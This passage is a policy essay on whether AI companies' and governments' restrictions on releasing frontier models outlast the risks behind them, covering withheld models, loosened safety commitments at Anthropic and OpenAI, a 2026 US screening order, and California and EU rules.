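The cases of 2026 look different, since Anthropic gave up sales by limiting Mythos Preview, and OpenAI did the same by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. But these restrictions are months old, and few people think the dangers behind them have passed, so we can't yet tell from them whether a costly restriction would outlast the risk that justified it. Anthropic has already widened access to its strongest models several times.

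Anthropic has also had to back down once. When it released Fable 5 on 9 June, it told users whenever a safeguard had switched them to an older model, unless the safeguard had detected distillation. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts that AI researchers objected to the hidden switch, and that the company apologised and made it visible two days later. Users could object only because they had learned of the practice, so a restriction that nobody outside the company knows about could last much longer.

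### Did GPT-2's danger pass, or arrive later?

GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no significant misuse of the smaller versions and that this gave it the confidence to publish the largest. The appearance of rival models also influenced the decision, so it depended less on evidence than that account suggests. But the weights have been public since 2019 without any known disaster.

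But the ability OpenAI's staff feared kept improving in later models. In 2020, readers generally could not tell GPT-3's fake news articles from real ones. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems had out-argued champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money.

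The study measured persuasion, but someone running an influence operation must also reach people, avoid detection and overcome distrust. A more persuasive model helps with only part of that. Still, the result makes it hard to call OpenAI's concern in 2019 foolish. Its staff overestimated the danger of GPT-2, but they correctly predicted that machines would become much better at changing people's minds.

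OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of its most serious risks, so in this case the risk outlasted the restriction. In March 2024, the company listed "individualized persuasion" among the dangers to be assessed under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. By August 2025, according to Wallace and colleagues, the framework tracked only biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. OpenAI may still forbid propaganda in its terms of use, but a model's power to persuade, which was close to the original reason for withholding GPT-2, could no longer hold up a release under the framework.

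### Promises that weakened in 2026

Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Since 2023, the company had promised to pause development whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped that promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

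A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that pauses when a rival is about to build the same thing may lose a great deal and protect nobody. But the new condition also removes the commitment when several companies are at a similar stage, which is when each is most tempted to cut corners. When the policy changed, nobody had found that the danger had decreased. On the day the revised policy took effect, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview, the model it would soon consider too dangerous to release to the public, though the timing does not show that one decision caused the other.

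Six weeks later Anthropic withheld that model, although its policy did not require it to. The company was acting more cautiously even though its rules had come to constrain it less. A voluntary decision to withhold a model protects people as well as a required one while it lasts, but outsiders have less reason to count on the company making the same decision again.

OpenAI's position shifted too. In 2024 it wrote that it would not train a model with a "Critical" level of risk unless its precautions could reduce that risk to "Medium" or lower. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra despite the model's Critical rating for cybersecurity, and restricted only its full cyber functions. OpenAI had revised its framework in the meantime, so the labels may not mean quite the same thing, and it could argue that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for the public version. Even so, it responded to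 the Critical rating by restricting who could use the model, although its earlier policy had seemed to treat such a rating as a reason not to build one.

In the same 2024 comment, OpenAI also suggested that the developer of a very dangerous model might give operators of important infrastructure time to prepare by warning them or limiting API access. It compared this to responsible disclosure in computer security. The trusted-access programmes of 2026 put much of that suggestion into practice.

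### Government screening before release

The US had already dropped rules on pre-release testing once, for political reasons. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order requiring AI developers to test certain models and report the results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 because he wanted lighter regulation, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*.

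Trump restored a weaker form of screening by executive order on 2 June 2026, two months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) told agencies to develop secret tests of models' hacking abilities and to decide which models were strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before their trusted partners received it. The government would also help choose those partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

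An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump delayed signing it after the industry and his former AI adviser David Sacks objected. The final text also rules out reading the relevant section as authority for compulsory licences or permits. The Stimson Center's description of the order as a mandate for federal screening is misleading, because the order required agencies to create the system but did not require developers to use it.

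Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the voluntary system could become a foundation for stricter oversight. Within weeks, the government had already forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol. Officials had ways to compel or press a company regardless of what the new order allowed. The suspension of Fable 5 ended once Anthropic had a better safeguard, so it was lifted for a reason related to the danger.

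The Stimson Center worries that officials could use such powers to punish companies they dislike, noting that the government had recently clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models. It concedes that a temporary limit on Mythos Preview may have been right, but argues that restriction "will not be an evergreen solution" because open-weight developers will catch up. It would rather see the money go towards repairing software. Restriction and repair are compatible for a while, since a delay is most useful when people use it to make repairs, but the Center's argument counts against an indefinite restriction.

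### What is binding, and what has an end date

In September 2026 the heads of six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord with Trump at the White House. They agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court. It may make careless releases less likely, though it mainly covers how companies supervise themselves rather than which models they may release.

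Binding rules exist in California and the European Union. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* compares them.

| Measure | What it requires before a release | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Nothing from developers who do not volunteer | Binding on agencies only |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls and outside audits, but no specific test | None in law |
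| California's frontier AI law | A review of catastrophic risks and of the measures against them | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | For companies that signed the code, a finding that the risk is acceptable | Fines under the Act of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |

California allows a company to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk, provided the company has considered the risk and its precautions. The EU comes closer to a ban. Companies that signed its code, including Anthropic, must finish their risk assessment two weeks before they put a model on the European market, and may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. The European Commission has had the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Companies still make the first judgement, and it is uncertain how far the EU's AI Act covers a model that is not sold in Europe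 but is used elsewhere to attack European computers.

These laws make the existing practice of assessing models before release mandatory. A company can still release a restricted model after improving its safeguards, so the laws do not make any model's restriction permanent. In that respect they resemble the containment rules of the 1970s more than the secrecy laws on nuclear weapons.

Time limits are much rarer, and without one a developer never has to explain why a restriction is still in place. Trump's order gives the government up to 30 days of early access to each model, but it does not limit how long the developer may then restrict it. OpenAI set no date for publishing GPT-3's weights, and Anthropic set none for opening Mythos Preview to the public.
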